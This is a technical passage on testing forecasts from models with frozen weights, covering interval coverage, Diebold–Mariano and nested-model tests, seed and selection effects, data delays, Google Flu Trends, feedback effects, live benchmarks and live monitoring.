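The score is correct for absolute error, because a forecast of zero minimizes that error when more than half the days are dry. But it does not help a reservoir manager who needs to know how much rain to expect. A squared-error measure would favor an accurate forecast of the mean, and a measure that scores the whole forecast distribution would show whether a model gives high probability to the amounts that fell. Yang and colleagues recommend checking, before quoting a measure, that it changes when the model does. An easy way to check is to score a deliberately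 poor model alongside the real ones.

### Prediction intervals from a frozen model

A 95% prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome on 95% of dates. For a model with fixed weights and roughly normal errors, the usual interval is $\hat{y}_{t+1|t} \pm 1.96\,\hat{\sigma}$, where $\hat{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the training errors. If software freezes $\hat{\sigma}$ along with the weights, the interval keeps the same width even when the series becomes more volatile.

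If the true error size in the test period is $k$ times $\hat{\sigma}$, the interval's actual coverage is

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96}{k}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the inflation model $k$ is about 1.46, so its nominal 95% interval would cover only about 82% of outcomes.

Average coverage can look right even when the interval is too wide in calm periods and too narrow in turbulent ones. Suppose errors are 0.7 times their training size in the calm half of a test and 1.2 times in the turbulent half. Coverage is then 99.5% in the first half and 90% in the second, which averages to about 95%. A tester should therefore report coverage separately for calm and turbulent periods, or for each year. Coverage estimates from short tests are also imprecise. If true coverage is 95%, the standard error of measured coverage is 1.4 percentage points with 250 forecasts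 and 3.4 with the 41 inflation forecasts.

Coverage also doesn't measure width, since a very wide interval can cover every outcome. The pinball loss penalises both poor coverage and excessive width. For a forecast $q$ of the 97.5% quantile, the loss is $0.975\,(y-q)$ when the outcome $y$ lies above $q$ and $0.025\,(q-y)$ when it lies below. A bound that is too low therefore incurs a large loss on the days when the outcome exceeds it, while one that is too high incurs a small loss every day.

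The usual fix is to update the interval width with a fixed rule, for example by computing $\hat{\sigma}$ from the last 60 forecast errors. The weights don't change, and each interval uses only errors already known at its forecast origin.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

Diebold and Mariano (1995) proposed the standard test of whether one set of forecasts is more accurate than another. For each test date, the tester computes the difference in loss, $d_t = L(e_{1,t}) - L(e_{2,t})$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the two forecasters' errors and $L$ is usually the squared error. The statistic is the average difference $\bar{d}$ divided by its standard error:

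$$DM = \frac{\bar{d}}{\sqrt{\hat{V}/P}}$$

If the two methods are equally accurate and $P$ is large, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution, and an absolute value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The first five quarters of the inflation test show the calculation, with the naive forecast as method 1 and the frozen AR(1) as method 2.

| Quarter | Naive error | AR(1) error | Difference in squared errors |
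|---|---|---|---|
| 1999Q3 | 1.43 | 0.80 | 1.41 |
| 1999Q4 | −0.50 | −0.74 | −0.29 |
| 2000Q1 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 2000Q2 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 2000Q3 | −1.42 | −1.43 | −0.02 |

The average difference is 0.346 and the variance of the differences is 0.356, so $DM = 0.346/\sqrt{0.356/5} = 1.30$. The AR(1) cut the MSE by 32%, but the reduction is not statistically significant. Five forecasts are too few for the normal approximation, and a single quarter accounts for most of the gain.

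This calculation assumes that the differences are unrelated from one quarter to the next. An ideal one-step forecast leaves uncorrelated errors, but real one-step errors are often correlated because the model is misspecified or unstable, as Ashley noted in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements* (2003). Fixed weights make this more likely. Once the weights are out of date, the frozen model can lose to its rival for months at a stretch. The remedy is to replace the plain variance with a long-run variance:

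$$\hat{V} = \hat{\gamma}_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(1-\frac{k}{K+1}\right)\hat{\gamma}_k$$

Here $\hat{\gamma}_k$ is the covariance between loss differences $k$ dates apart, and $K$ is the largest gap included. Suppose 100 forecasts give an average loss difference of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.50. Ignoring autocorrelation gives $DM = 2.0$ and a p-value of 0.046. If neighbouring differences have a correlation of 0.3 that fades geometrically at longer gaps, the long-run variance is 1.86 times as large, so $DM$ falls to 1.47 and the p-value rises to 0.14.

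### Estimated weights and nested models

The simplest form of the test treats forecasts as given, but the weights behind them come from a finite sample. West (1996) worked out what this adds to the variance. For the fixed scheme, Clark and McCracken give West's result as

$$\Omega = S_{ff} + \frac{P}{R}\,F B S_{hh} B' F'$$

where $R$ is the number of training observations and $P$ the number of test forecasts. $S_{ff}$ is the variance there would be if the true weights were known. The second term is the noise from estimating them, and $F$ measures how strongly the average loss responds to a small change in the weights.

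Suppose a model always forecasts the training mean, and we test it for bias by checking whether its average test error differs from zero. With $R$ training and $P$ test observations, the variance of the average error is $\sigma^2(1/P + 1/R)$ instead of $\sigma^2/P$, because the training mean is also uncertain. The standard error is therefore 12% larger than $\sigma/\sqrt{P}$ with 162 training and 41 test quarters, and 41% larger when the training and test periods are equally long.

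The extra term disappears when the tester compares least-squares models by squared error. Near the best weights, a small change in the weights hardly affects the average squared error, so $F$ is zero.

However, this argument requires that the two models differ. Two models are nested if one is a special case of the other. For example, the naive forecast is an AR(1) with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. If the simpler model is true, both models produce identical forecasts at the true weights, so every $d_t$ is zero and so is the variance in the formula. Any difference seen in practice is then estimation noise, which usually makes the larger model slightly worse. As a result, a test that uses the usual critical value of 1.96 will often miss real predictability.

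Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, describe statistics for this case. One of them, MSE-F, divides the sum of the loss differences by the larger model's MSE. Its distribution isn't normal, so they find critical values by simulation. For one-step forecasts the steps are:

1. Fit the small model to the whole sample and keep its fitted values.
2. Fit the large model and keep its residuals.
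3. Multiply each residual by a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and add it to the small model's fitted value. In the resulting artificial series, the small model is correct.
4. Run the whole forecast comparison on the artificial series and record the statistic.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and reject equal accuracy if the real statistic is above the 95th percentile.

The theory assumes a stationary series, so for data close to a random walk both models should forecast the change instead of the level.

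Giacomini and White (2006) test accuracy at the weights estimated from a sample of the given size, whereas West tests accuracy at the unknown true weights. Clark and McCracken explain that a test like West's may favour a larger model that forecasts worse, because its extra weights have predictive value but their estimates are too noisy in the available sample. Giacomini and White's approach is therefore the relevant one for someone about to run a model with frozen weights. It also allows nested models to be compared using normal critical values under the fixed scheme, because the training sample stays the same size while the test sample grows.

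### How long the test has to be

Ashley simulated pairs of forecasters with equal true accuracy and recorded how large a gap in MSE appears by chance. The table shows the smallest MSE reduction that is significant at the 5% level, calculated from the resulting critical ratios, for normally distributed errors with no autocorrelation.

| Test forecasts | Models' errors uncorrelated | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
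|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 54% | 49% | 29% |
| 40 | 41% | 37% | 21% |
| 80 | 31% | 28% | 15% |
| 160 | 22% | 20% | 11% |

Ashley concludes that a 20% reduction typically needs more than 100 test observations to be statistically significant. Correlation between the two models' errors makes a reduction easier to detect, because errors caused by the same surprises cancel in the comparison. Strong autocorrelation makes detection harder, and the 15% in the table becomes 37% if both error series have an autocorrelation of 0.9.

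Two of Ashley's examples use real data. In the first, a simple model of quarterly growth in the Dow Jones index had a 16% lower MSE than a no-change forecast over 96 quarters from 1975 to 1998, and the Diebold–Mariano test gave a p-value of 0.06. In the second, a model of US wheat consumption based on Kansas City prices beat one based on Chicago prices by 19% over only 16 quarters. The result appeared highly significant but depended heavily on one extreme quarter in 1996. Without that quarter, the margin was 15% and the median significance level was 8%.

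One-step comparisons with the naive forecast involve smaller gaps in error, but the two forecasts' errors are also very highly correlated. For the AR(1) series with $\varphi = 0.9$, the correlation between the ideal model's errors and the naive errors is about 0.97. By the same kind of calculation, the ideal model's 5% advantage in MSE has only a 50% chance of being significant after about 200 forecasts and an 80% chance after about 470, which is almost two years of trading days or 39 years of monthly data. These figures assume a perfect model.

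### Training seeds and test periods

A neural network's score also depends on the random seed, which sets its starting weights and the order of its training examples. *OrangeTree* (2026) reports an MSE of 0.432 for one model, averaged over five seeds, on ETTh1, a small dataset from electricity transformers. The next-best model scored 0.438. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.008, larger than the lead of 0.006. On a larger transformer dataset the lead was 0.011 and the standard deviation 0.001, so that lead is too large to come from the choice of seed.

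Other studies find a similar pattern of stable leaders and unstable middle ranks. In *Monotone-Constrained Diffusion Models for Long-Horizon Production Forecasting* (2026), the top three of six models were the same on three seeds, but one model came fourth on the first seed and last on the other two. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) repeated training with three seeds and found that all 12 leading models kept their places while exact rankings varied. Seeds don't always matter much, as *AROpt* (2026) found standard deviations mostly below 0.005 on weather data. However, its main results use a single fixed seed, following the earlier work it compares itself with.

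Averaging over more seeds reduces this source of variation, but not the variation due to the choice of test dates. Ye trained seven network designs with ten seeds for each of eight test years, or 560 models in all. Each design therefore has 80 scores, but dividing their spread by $\sqrt{80}$ would greatly overstate the precision of their average, because the ten models for a given year are all tested on the same market data.

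The choice of test period can change the winner. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) compared 12 models on new data every week, and over four consecutive weeks the lead moved among Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS. *Learning to forecast* (2022) analyses a contest to forecast the DAX index, temperature and wind. When the organisers resampled the forecast dates to create 10,000 alternative histories, the actual winner won only 48.5% of them, and the runner-up won 31.8%. Resampling blocks of consecutive dates provides a similar check for any walk-forward test and preserves the autocorrelation.

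The choice of series adds to the uncertainty. Liu and colleagues drew random subsets from the 190 series in their TimesX benchmark. With subsets of 10 to 40 series, about the size of most comparable benchmarks, the models' score ranges overlapped so much that the ranking could change substantially between subsets. Roque et al. (2025), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, estimate that testing on six datasets instead of three cuts the risk of naming the wrong best method by about 40%. Brigato et al. (2026), in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, trained about 5,000 networks on 14 datasets and found that slight changes in the set-up or the error measure could alter which of eight models looked best.

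### The same dates for every model

The Diebold–Mariano test pairs errors by date, so both models need a forecast for every date. Without pairing, a model that skips a turbulent month gets a lower error without forecasting any better. Dates often go missing because one model needs a longer input window or a warm-up period, or because its inputs have gaps. The simplest fix is to score all models only on the dates they share.

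Some published scores omit dates because of a software setting called `drop_last`. Neural network software processes test windows in batches of, say, 128. If the number of windows isn't a multiple of 128, the last batch is smaller, and `drop_last` discards it. *XCTFormer* (2026) explains that many programs average the error within each batch and then average the batches, so keeping a smaller last batch would give its windows too much weight.

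With 300 daily test forecasts and a batch size of 128, a program that drops the last incomplete batch scores 256 forecasts and omits 44. The omitted forecasts are normally for the latest dates, when the frozen weights are oldest and errors may well be largest. With a batch size of 32 it would omit only 12, so the reported error depends on a setting unrelated to forecasting. If the program keeps the last batch but still averages the three batches equally, each of the final 44 days counts 2.9 times as much as each earlier day. XCTFormer weights each batch by its size, which solves both problems.

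Ait Yahia and colleagues checked the official code of 16 published models in September 2026. Five repositories still dropped the last test batch by default, not counting one that predates the first reports of the bug. One of them, xPatch, keeps the setting so its results match older published ones, and reports separate results without it. TFB doesn't drop the last batch. When the gap between test windows doesn't divide the test period evenly, TFB's *Source code for ts_benchmark.evaluation.strategy.rolling_forecast* adds one final window so the end of the series counts. That window overlaps the one before it, so a few dates count twice. This can't happen with one-step forecasts made on every date.

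### The best of many

Suppose a tester evaluates 100 models that are all exactly as accurate as the naive forecast, and their test scores vary independently by chance. On average, the best of them will look about 2.5 standard errors better than it is, which is the expected maximum of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution. The figure is 1.5 for 10 models and 3.2 for 1,000. A DM statistic of 2.5 would be convincing for a model chosen in advance, but it is roughly what chance alone would give the best of 100 such models. For the same reason, validation error is too low after early stopping and tuning.

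Correlation between scores reduces the winner's expected advantage from luck. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.8, the advantage falls from 2.5 standard errors to about 1.1.

White (2000) proposed the Reality Check for this situation. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) describes it as a bootstrap test of whether the best performer is genuinely superior, given all the candidates the researcher examined. Each resample keeps the candidates' losses on the same dates together, so the test accounts for their correlation. But it needs the losses of every candidate, including those the researcher abandoned.

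Other methods limit what a tester can learn from the test data. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), on automated searches for trading strategies, cites two such methods from 2015. The Ladder, by Blum and Hardt, updates a contestant's published score only when a new submission beats it by a clear margin. The reusable holdout, by Dwork and colleagues, adds noise to answers drawn from the test data, so repeated queries reveal less about the data.

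### Backtest overfitting and the deflated Sharpe ratio

Researchers in finance have studied selection closely, because computers can try thousands of trading rules on the same price history. They usually score a rule by its Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. Multiplying an annual Sharpe ratio by the square root of the number of years gives roughly a t-statistic. *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) calculates that a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs 43 years of data before it can be distinguished from noise with 99.9% confidence.

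Bailey, Borwein, López de Prado and Zhu introduced the probability of backtest overfitting, which is the probability that the candidate with the best score on one part of the data ranks below the median on the rest. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) estimates it by combinatorially symmetric cross-validation. The researcher divides the record of all candidates' returns into an even number of blocks, such as eight, and for each of the 70 ways of choosing four, finds the best candidate on those four and its rank on the other four. The estimate is the share of cases in which that rank is below the median. If all the candidates are equally good, it should be near 50%.

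The same calculation works for forecasting models, with losses in place of returns, and needs no retraining. As *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) points out, its main limitation is that it evaluates only the choice among candidates. A hundred equally excellent models would score about 50%, and so would a hundred useless ones. Adding obviously bad candidates lowers the estimate, because the best candidate then beats the median easily. The calculation also ignores the order of the blocks, so it can miss a model that is steadily losing accuracy.

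The deflated Sharpe ratio, from Bailey and López de Prado (2014), corrects the winner's score for the number of trials. With normally distributed returns it is approximately

$$\text{DSR} = \Phi\!\left((SR - SR_0)\sqrt{y}\right), \qquad SR_0 = s \cdot E[\max\nolimits_N]$$

where $SR$ is the winner's annual Sharpe ratio, $y$ is the number of years, $s$ is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across trials, and $E[\max_N]$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. The full formula also corrects for skewness and for fat tails, which matter less with daily returns than with monthly ones.

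Suppose a strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 1.0 over five years. If it was the only strategy tried, the probability that its true Sharpe ratio is above zero is 98.7% by this measure. If it is the best of 100 worthless strategies, $s$ is about $1/\sqrt{5} = 0.45$ and $SR_0$ is 1.13, so we would expect luck alone to produce a better result. The DSR is 0.38. With five years of data, a researcher can try only about 45 independent strategies before the expected best Sharpe ratio from luck alone reaches 1.

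The number of trials is hard to establish because researchers rarely record every variant they try, and variants of one idea aren't independent. *VST* (2026) reports a median Sharpe ratio of 0.71 for 20 portfolios selected from 852 candidates. It treats the deflation benchmark as an upper bound because the candidates are correlated. The full correction wasn't possible because the system had saved only summary Sharpe ratios, not the returns behind them. Saving every candidate's forecasts or returns during the search avoids this problem and allows the other two methods to be used.

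These corrections don't account for errors in the calculation itself. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* points out that a strategy can pass every test for multiple trials and still get materially different Sharpe ratios from different backtesting programs. Warm-up errors and dropped batches cause the same problem for forecasters on a smaller scale.

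## What a good result says about live performance

If a result has no leakage, a sensible baseline, a significant margin and only a few candidates, it is a good estimate of one frozen model's average next-step error over one stretch of history, with each true value arriving before the next forecast was due. It is a guide to live performance only if live data arrive as promptly as they did in the test, the decision depends on the next value, and the series keeps behaving as it did. Acting on the forecasts must also cost little and not change the outcome.

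### When the latest value arrives late

A test on past data can always supply the latest value. Suppose the bakery's tills report a day late, so that on the evening of day $t$ the newest figure is for day $t-1$. The forecast for day $t+1$ is then really a two-step forecast. For an AR(1) series with a mean of zero, slope $\varphi$ and noise variance 1,

$$y_{t+1} = \varphi^2 y_{t-1} + \varphi\,\varepsilon_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

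The best forecast is $\varphi^2 y_{t-1}$, and its mean squared error is $1+\varphi^2$ instead of 1. With a slope of 0.72, as in the inflation model, the one-day delay raises the mean squared error by 52%, to 1.518, and the RMSE by 23%.

This is the best case, because it assumes the forecaster knows the value is old. If a program applies the one-step slope to the latest value in the database, it forecasts $0.72\,y_{t-1}$ instead of $0.518\,y_{t-1}$. The wrong slope adds $(\varphi-\varphi^2)^2/(1-\varphi^2) = 0.084$ to the mean squared error, making the RMSE 27% higher than with data that arrive on time. The table gives each RMSE relative to the ideal one-step forecast.

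| Latest value | Slope adjusted for the delay | One-step slope on the old value | Naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| One day late | 1.23 | 1.27 | 1.41 |
| Two days late | 1.34 | 1.43 | 1.61 |

The naive forecast loses the most accuracy when the data come a day late. With the adjusted slope, the model's skill against it rises from 7% to 13%, even though both forecasts get worse, so a tester who reports only skill would miss this.

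The test can account for the delay by ending the history at $t-1$ for every forecast of $t+1$. Measuring the delay's effect this way is better than calculating it, because the formula assumes that the series still follows the model. In the inflation test, the RMSE rose only 4%, from 3.29 for one-step forecasts to 3.42 for two-step forecasts.

Singh, Ogunfunmi and Das (2026), in *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics*, recount a criticism that an earlier study of bond returns used economic figures that can come out up to two months after the month they describe.

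Inputs can also go missing more often than they did in the test. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (Nicolaysen, 2026) forecasts the carbon intensity of electricity in nine Norwegian and Swedish price zones. The data pipeline treats hours with pumped storage as missing and fills them in. In one Norwegian zone, 9.5% of hours were missing in 2025, but 54.5% were missing in the second half of October 2026, including one gap of 111 hours. In another zone, the filled series was constant for the whole October window, so every model except one had zero error.

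The filling rule interpolates the first six hours of each gap, so it uses a later value that a live forecaster would not have yet. A more realistic test would blank out recent inputs about as often as they go missing from the live feed, and fill them only from earlier data.

### Decisions that need more than the next value

A one-step error is directly useful only if the decision covers one step. If the bakery orders flour for a week, it needs the error of a seven-day total. Treating the daily errors as independent suggests $\sqrt{7} = 2.6$ times the one-day error. In an AR(1) with slope 0.72, however, a surprise on Monday also raises sales on the following days, and the forecast issued on Sunday misses all of it. The error of the weekly total is

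$$\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{7}\left(\frac{1-\varphi^k}{1-\varphi}\right)^2} = 6.6$$

times the one-day error, two and a half times the simple estimate. A bakery that sized its safety stock from the one-step score would run out of flour far too often.

For this reason, Shchur and colleagues chose horizons to fit practical needs, such as 168 steps for hourly energy demand and 30 for daily retail sales. Nicolaysen uses 96 hours because people who shift electricity use to cleaner hours need forecasts one to four days ahead. The same frozen weights can produce forecasts at all these horizons, but accuracy has to be scored separately for each one.

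### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is a well-known case of a forecasting model failing after a promising start. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness about two weeks late. In 2008, Google researchers proposed estimating the current share from web searches, which are available almost immediately. They chose the search terms from 50 million candidates by how well they matched 1,152 past data points. After the model missed the 2009 flu pandemic, Google's engineers revised it, and it then ran with few changes until late 2013, with its weights fixed while new search data came in every week.

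Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues report in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* that Google Flu Trends' estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. In the 2012–13 season, it estimated more than double the CDC's figure. The same team had earlier compared it with a simple model based on past CDC reports and the time of year. The average error was 0.486 percentage points for Google Flu Trends and 0.311 for the simple model, even though the simple model used reports at least two weeks old. A model that combined the two sources had an average error of 0.232.

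Google's engineers blamed heavy news coverage of flu, which may have prompted healthy people to search for it. Lazer and colleagues doubt this, because large proportional errors had already appeared a season earlier, and the model had performed better during the coverage of the 2005–06 bird flu outbreak and the 2009 pandemic. They suspect that changes to Google's search engine were at least partly responsible. For example, Google had begun suggesting related searches, so the number of flu searches could rise even if flu cases did not.

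The engineers updated the model in 2013. Over the next 30 weeks, its average error was 0.211, against 0.233 for the simple model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its estimates were still too high in 23 of 31 weeks. Adding its estimates and past errors to the simple model reduced the average error to 0.085. Even that improvement was not statistically significant over so few weeks, but a similar improvement across the ten US health regions was significant.

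A clean historical test might not have exposed the problem. infoDOCKET's *What We Can Learn From the Epic Failure of Google Flu Trends* (2015) excerpts an article in which the researchers describe good performance for two to three years, followed by serious failure, so a two-year test could fall entirely within a good period. The simple model was more reliable because each CDC report, although late, brought its next forecast back towards the truth. Google's engineers had left past CDC reports out of the inputs, so nothing corrected their model when the meaning of a search changed.

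### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts in live use can affect the series they predict, which cannot happen in a historical test. Suppose a bakery uses the smoothing model with $\alpha = 0.5$ and always bakes one loaf more than the forecast. If demand rises to 30 loaves a day when the forecast is 23, the shop sells all 24 loaves, and the model receives 24 as the day's sales. Its next forecast is 23.5. The forecast takes twelve days to reach 29, whereas in a historical test the same model would close 94% of the gap in four days. The logged error on each of those days is only one loaf, so the forecast looks accurate in the records even though some customers leave without bread.

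Xu and colleagues say future research needs methods for handling such feedback. The best measurements of its size come from finance, because traders who learn of a profitable pattern can trade on it until the profit disappears.

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 variables that published studies had linked to later share returns. For each variable, they measured the monthly return from buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and selling short the fifth with the lowest.

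| Period | Average monthly return |
|---|---|
| The original study's sample | 0.582% |
| After the sample, before publication | 0.402% |
| After publication | 0.264% |

McLean and Pontiff compared each variable with its own earlier record and estimated declines of 26% before publication and 58% after it. They treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of statistical bias, such as selecting variables that looked good by chance, because some traders probably knew of the research before it was published. They attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to trading by people who had read the research.

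Other things changed over the same decades, but the decline after publication remained after adjusting for a general time trend. After publication, returns on a variable's portfolio also moved more closely with those of other published variables and less closely with those of unpublished ones, as one would expect if the same investors were trading on all the published findings.

The middle row is the closest to a clean out-of-sample score, and it still exceeded the later return by about half. A better test procedure could not have removed that gap, because most of the trading that caused it had not happened yet.

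### Costs of acting on a forecast

Suppose a model's forecasts explain 0.5% of the variance of a share's daily returns, and the share typically moves 1% a day. Buying when the forecast is positive and selling short when it is negative earns about $\sqrt{0.005} \times 1\% \times 0.80 = 0.056\%$ a day before costs. If the forecast changes sign on half of all days, and each change means closing one position and opening the opposite one, the trader buys or sells one full position a day on average. A cost of 0.056% per trade then uses up the whole gain without changing the forecast's accuracy.

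In McLean and Pontiff's study, the returns that remained after publication were higher for shares that are hard to trade, where trading costs also reduce returns the most. Other users of forecasts face similar costs. A factory, for example, may pay to reschedule a shift each time the forecast changes. If costs matter, the test should score the decisions based on the forecasts as well as the forecasts themselves.

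### One path through history

A walk-forward test can contain thousands of forecasts and still cover only one sequence of events. Singh and colleagues forecast US Treasury yields over 47 years of daily data that include six recessions. ARIMA and naive forecasts were more accurate overall than tree models, recurrent networks and transformers, but not in one of the multi-year blocks that made up the record. Someone who tested only on that block would have chosen a different model.

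When researchers search for strategies that suit the one available history, the historical score can become a poor predictor of later performance. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) studied 888 trading strategies from Quantopian, an online platform where users wrote strategies and tested them on past prices. Each strategy had at least six months of later data. The Sharpe ratio in the historical test explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later Sharpe ratios.

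That relationship is weak partly because of noise. Suppose true annual Sharpe ratios differ between strategies with a standard deviation of 0.5, each historical test covers five years, and the later record covers six months. The later Sharpe ratio then has a standard error of about 1.4, and even unbiased historical tests would explain only about 6% of the variation in later Sharpe ratios. The study also found that the more historical tests a user had run on a strategy, the further its later performance fell short, which is stronger evidence of overfitting.

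### Live tests and their rankings

A live test records each forecast before the outcome exists, which rules out leakage by any route, including through pretrained weights. The M6 forecasting competition worked this way. Meyer and colleagues note that its targets were future values of financial assets instead of historical data. According to Xu and colleagues, M6 drew attention to the difference between predictive skill and profitable decisions.

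Unlike a competition, a live benchmark keeps running. *TS-Arena* (2025), from Marcel Meyer's group at Paderborn University, started with 186 electricity series. In each round, participants receive the history up to the present and must submit their forecasts before the next value appears. For data at 15-minute intervals, they have 14 minutes. The platform also stores earlier versions of its data, so a researcher can reconstruct what data was available to a model at any moment.

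*Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) is a similar benchmark based on activity in 400 popular software projects on GitHub, such as the number of new issues per day. The scores exclude the most recent forecast date because its outcomes may still be incomplete.

Both benchmarks evaluate four pretrained models that Shchur and colleagues had ranked on past data. The table shows how these four rank by point accuracy.

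| Model | Past data from seven fields | Electricity data, 2025 | GitHub activity, to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| TiRex | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

In all three columns, these models beat the seasonal naive forecast by a wide margin, but their order differs. Neither newer column is a fully live result. The 2025 electricity ranking replays past data, with each model entering only after its release date. The GitHub benchmark's first monthly forecast date was 1 October 2025, before the release of Chronos-2 and Moirai-2.0, so at least those models' forecasts must have been added later. The hourly results cover only a few days.

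The gaps between models are also small. On the electricity data, Chronos-2 has an Elo rating (a score from pairwise wins, as in chess) of 1289 and TiRex has 1270, with intervals of roughly 80 to 100 points on each side. Those intervals come from replaying the same rounds in shuffled order, so they measure how much the rating depends on the order of the rounds but not the uncertainty about how the models would do on other dates. TiRex has the lower average error, 0.682 against 0.732, but it entered in May and Chronos-2 in October, so the two averages cover different periods.

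Each benchmark uses different series, so the disagreement could come from the subject matter as easily as from the dates. Nicolaysen removes that difference by testing the same models on the same carbon-intensity series in 2025 and in a second period starting on 16 October 2026, the day after Mistral AI released Timestral, the newest of the pretrained models. The table shows the average percentage error over 96 hours.

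| Model | 2025, 361 origins | October 2026, 14 origins |
|---|---|---|
| Timestral, 209 million parameters | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| Timestral, 5 million parameters | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| Chronos-2 | 6.4 | 8.5 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 7.3 | 9.2 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 7.6 | 9.3 |

The models rank in the same order in both periods, but every model's error is 23% to 35% higher in the later one. Nicolaysen made the October forecasts after the outcomes were known, so this is a test on dates after release, not a live test. Two weeks in October may also be harder to forecast than a full year. Even so, anyone who had promised an error of 6.2% based on the 2025 result would have been wrong within days, although Timestral was still the better model.

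*LiveHouse-TS*, another live benchmark, also shows that pretrained models still have gaps in robustness when conditions shift across domains. However, Shchur and colleagues, who regard live and historical benchmarks as complementary, point out that researchers have to wait months for the outcomes of live tests.

### Running a live test

A forecaster with a frozen model and a good historical score can run a small live test of their own.

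A live test should log each forecast before its outcome exists, along with its origin, the time of issue, the model version and a copy of the inputs as they stood. Nicolaysen's system issues forecasts from all the models every day and stores each batch with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A public timestamping service then proves when the hash existed. The system records lost days as lost and never fills them in afterwards. Running live also reveals faults that historical tests don't. Soon after the log began, Nicolaysen had to fix a bug in how the program joined new data to old, and add a rule that skips a day when another heavy job is running.

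The delay between a forecast's origin and the time it is run has to be short relative to the horizon. Nicolaysen's program runs a few hours after its midnight origin, which matters little when the forecast covers four days. With the same delay in a test of one-hour-ahead forecasts, the outcome would already be known.

At first, the new model should run beside the existing system, with its forecasts logged but not used for decisions. Both are then tested on the same dates with the same late data, and a bad forecast from the new model does no harm. The comparison can still favour the old system. In the bakery example, the old model's forecast of 23 limits sales to 24, so a new model that correctly forecasts a demand of 30 appears to miss by six loaves. One solution is to record which days sold out. Another is to use the new model's forecasts in a few randomly chosen shops, which also shows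 how they affect sales.

It is better to set the length of the test and the decision rule in advance, because checking the results repeatedly and stopping as soon as one model looks significantly better produces false winners. With ten evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, one of two equally good models will look significantly better at some check about 19% of the time.

The length should follow from the smallest difference worth detecting. Before running any pretrained model, Nicolaysen calculated the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that a test would find significant 80% of the time. For large $n$ it is roughly

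$$\text{MDE} \approx 2.8\sqrt{V/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of origins and $V$ is the long-run variance of the loss difference, estimated at 7.65 from the two older models. With the corrections for a small sample, 14 origins give 2.99 percentage points. The observed differences were between 0.7 and 1.3 points, so under the rule fixed beforehand Nicolaysen reported all six comparisons as "not determined", although four had p-values below 0.05.

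That rule is strict, since a true difference of exactly 2.99 points would produce an observed difference below the threshold about half the time. By the same formula, detecting a difference of 1.3 points takes about 44 daily origins, or a little over six weeks. A seasonal business would need longer, because six weeks of autumn data don't show how the forecasts perform at Christmas.

Monitoring should continue after the switch. Breakdown tests are applied to a completed run, but a live monitor checks the errors every day, so it needs a higher threshold to avoid frequent false alarms.

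The first is a run of errors with the same sign. If a model's errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, a run of eight occurs about once in 255 forecasts, or five years of weekly data. Google Flu Trends estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, so they must have been too high for at least twelve weeks in a row at some point.

The second check compares the recent RMSE with the RMSE in the historical test. Over 60 forecasts with normally distributed errors, the RMSE varies by about 9% by chance, so chance will seldom trigger an alarm set at 25% above the test RMSE. The naive forecast should also stay in the log. If its error rises by a similar amount, the series has probably become harder to forecast, and refitting may not help.

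The forecaster should decide beforehand how to respond to an alarm, for example by refitting the model or falling back on the naive forecast. It makes sense to check the data feed first. In the AR(1) example, a feed that starts arriving one day late raises the RMSE by 27%, enough to set off the alarm even though the model and the series have not changed since the test.
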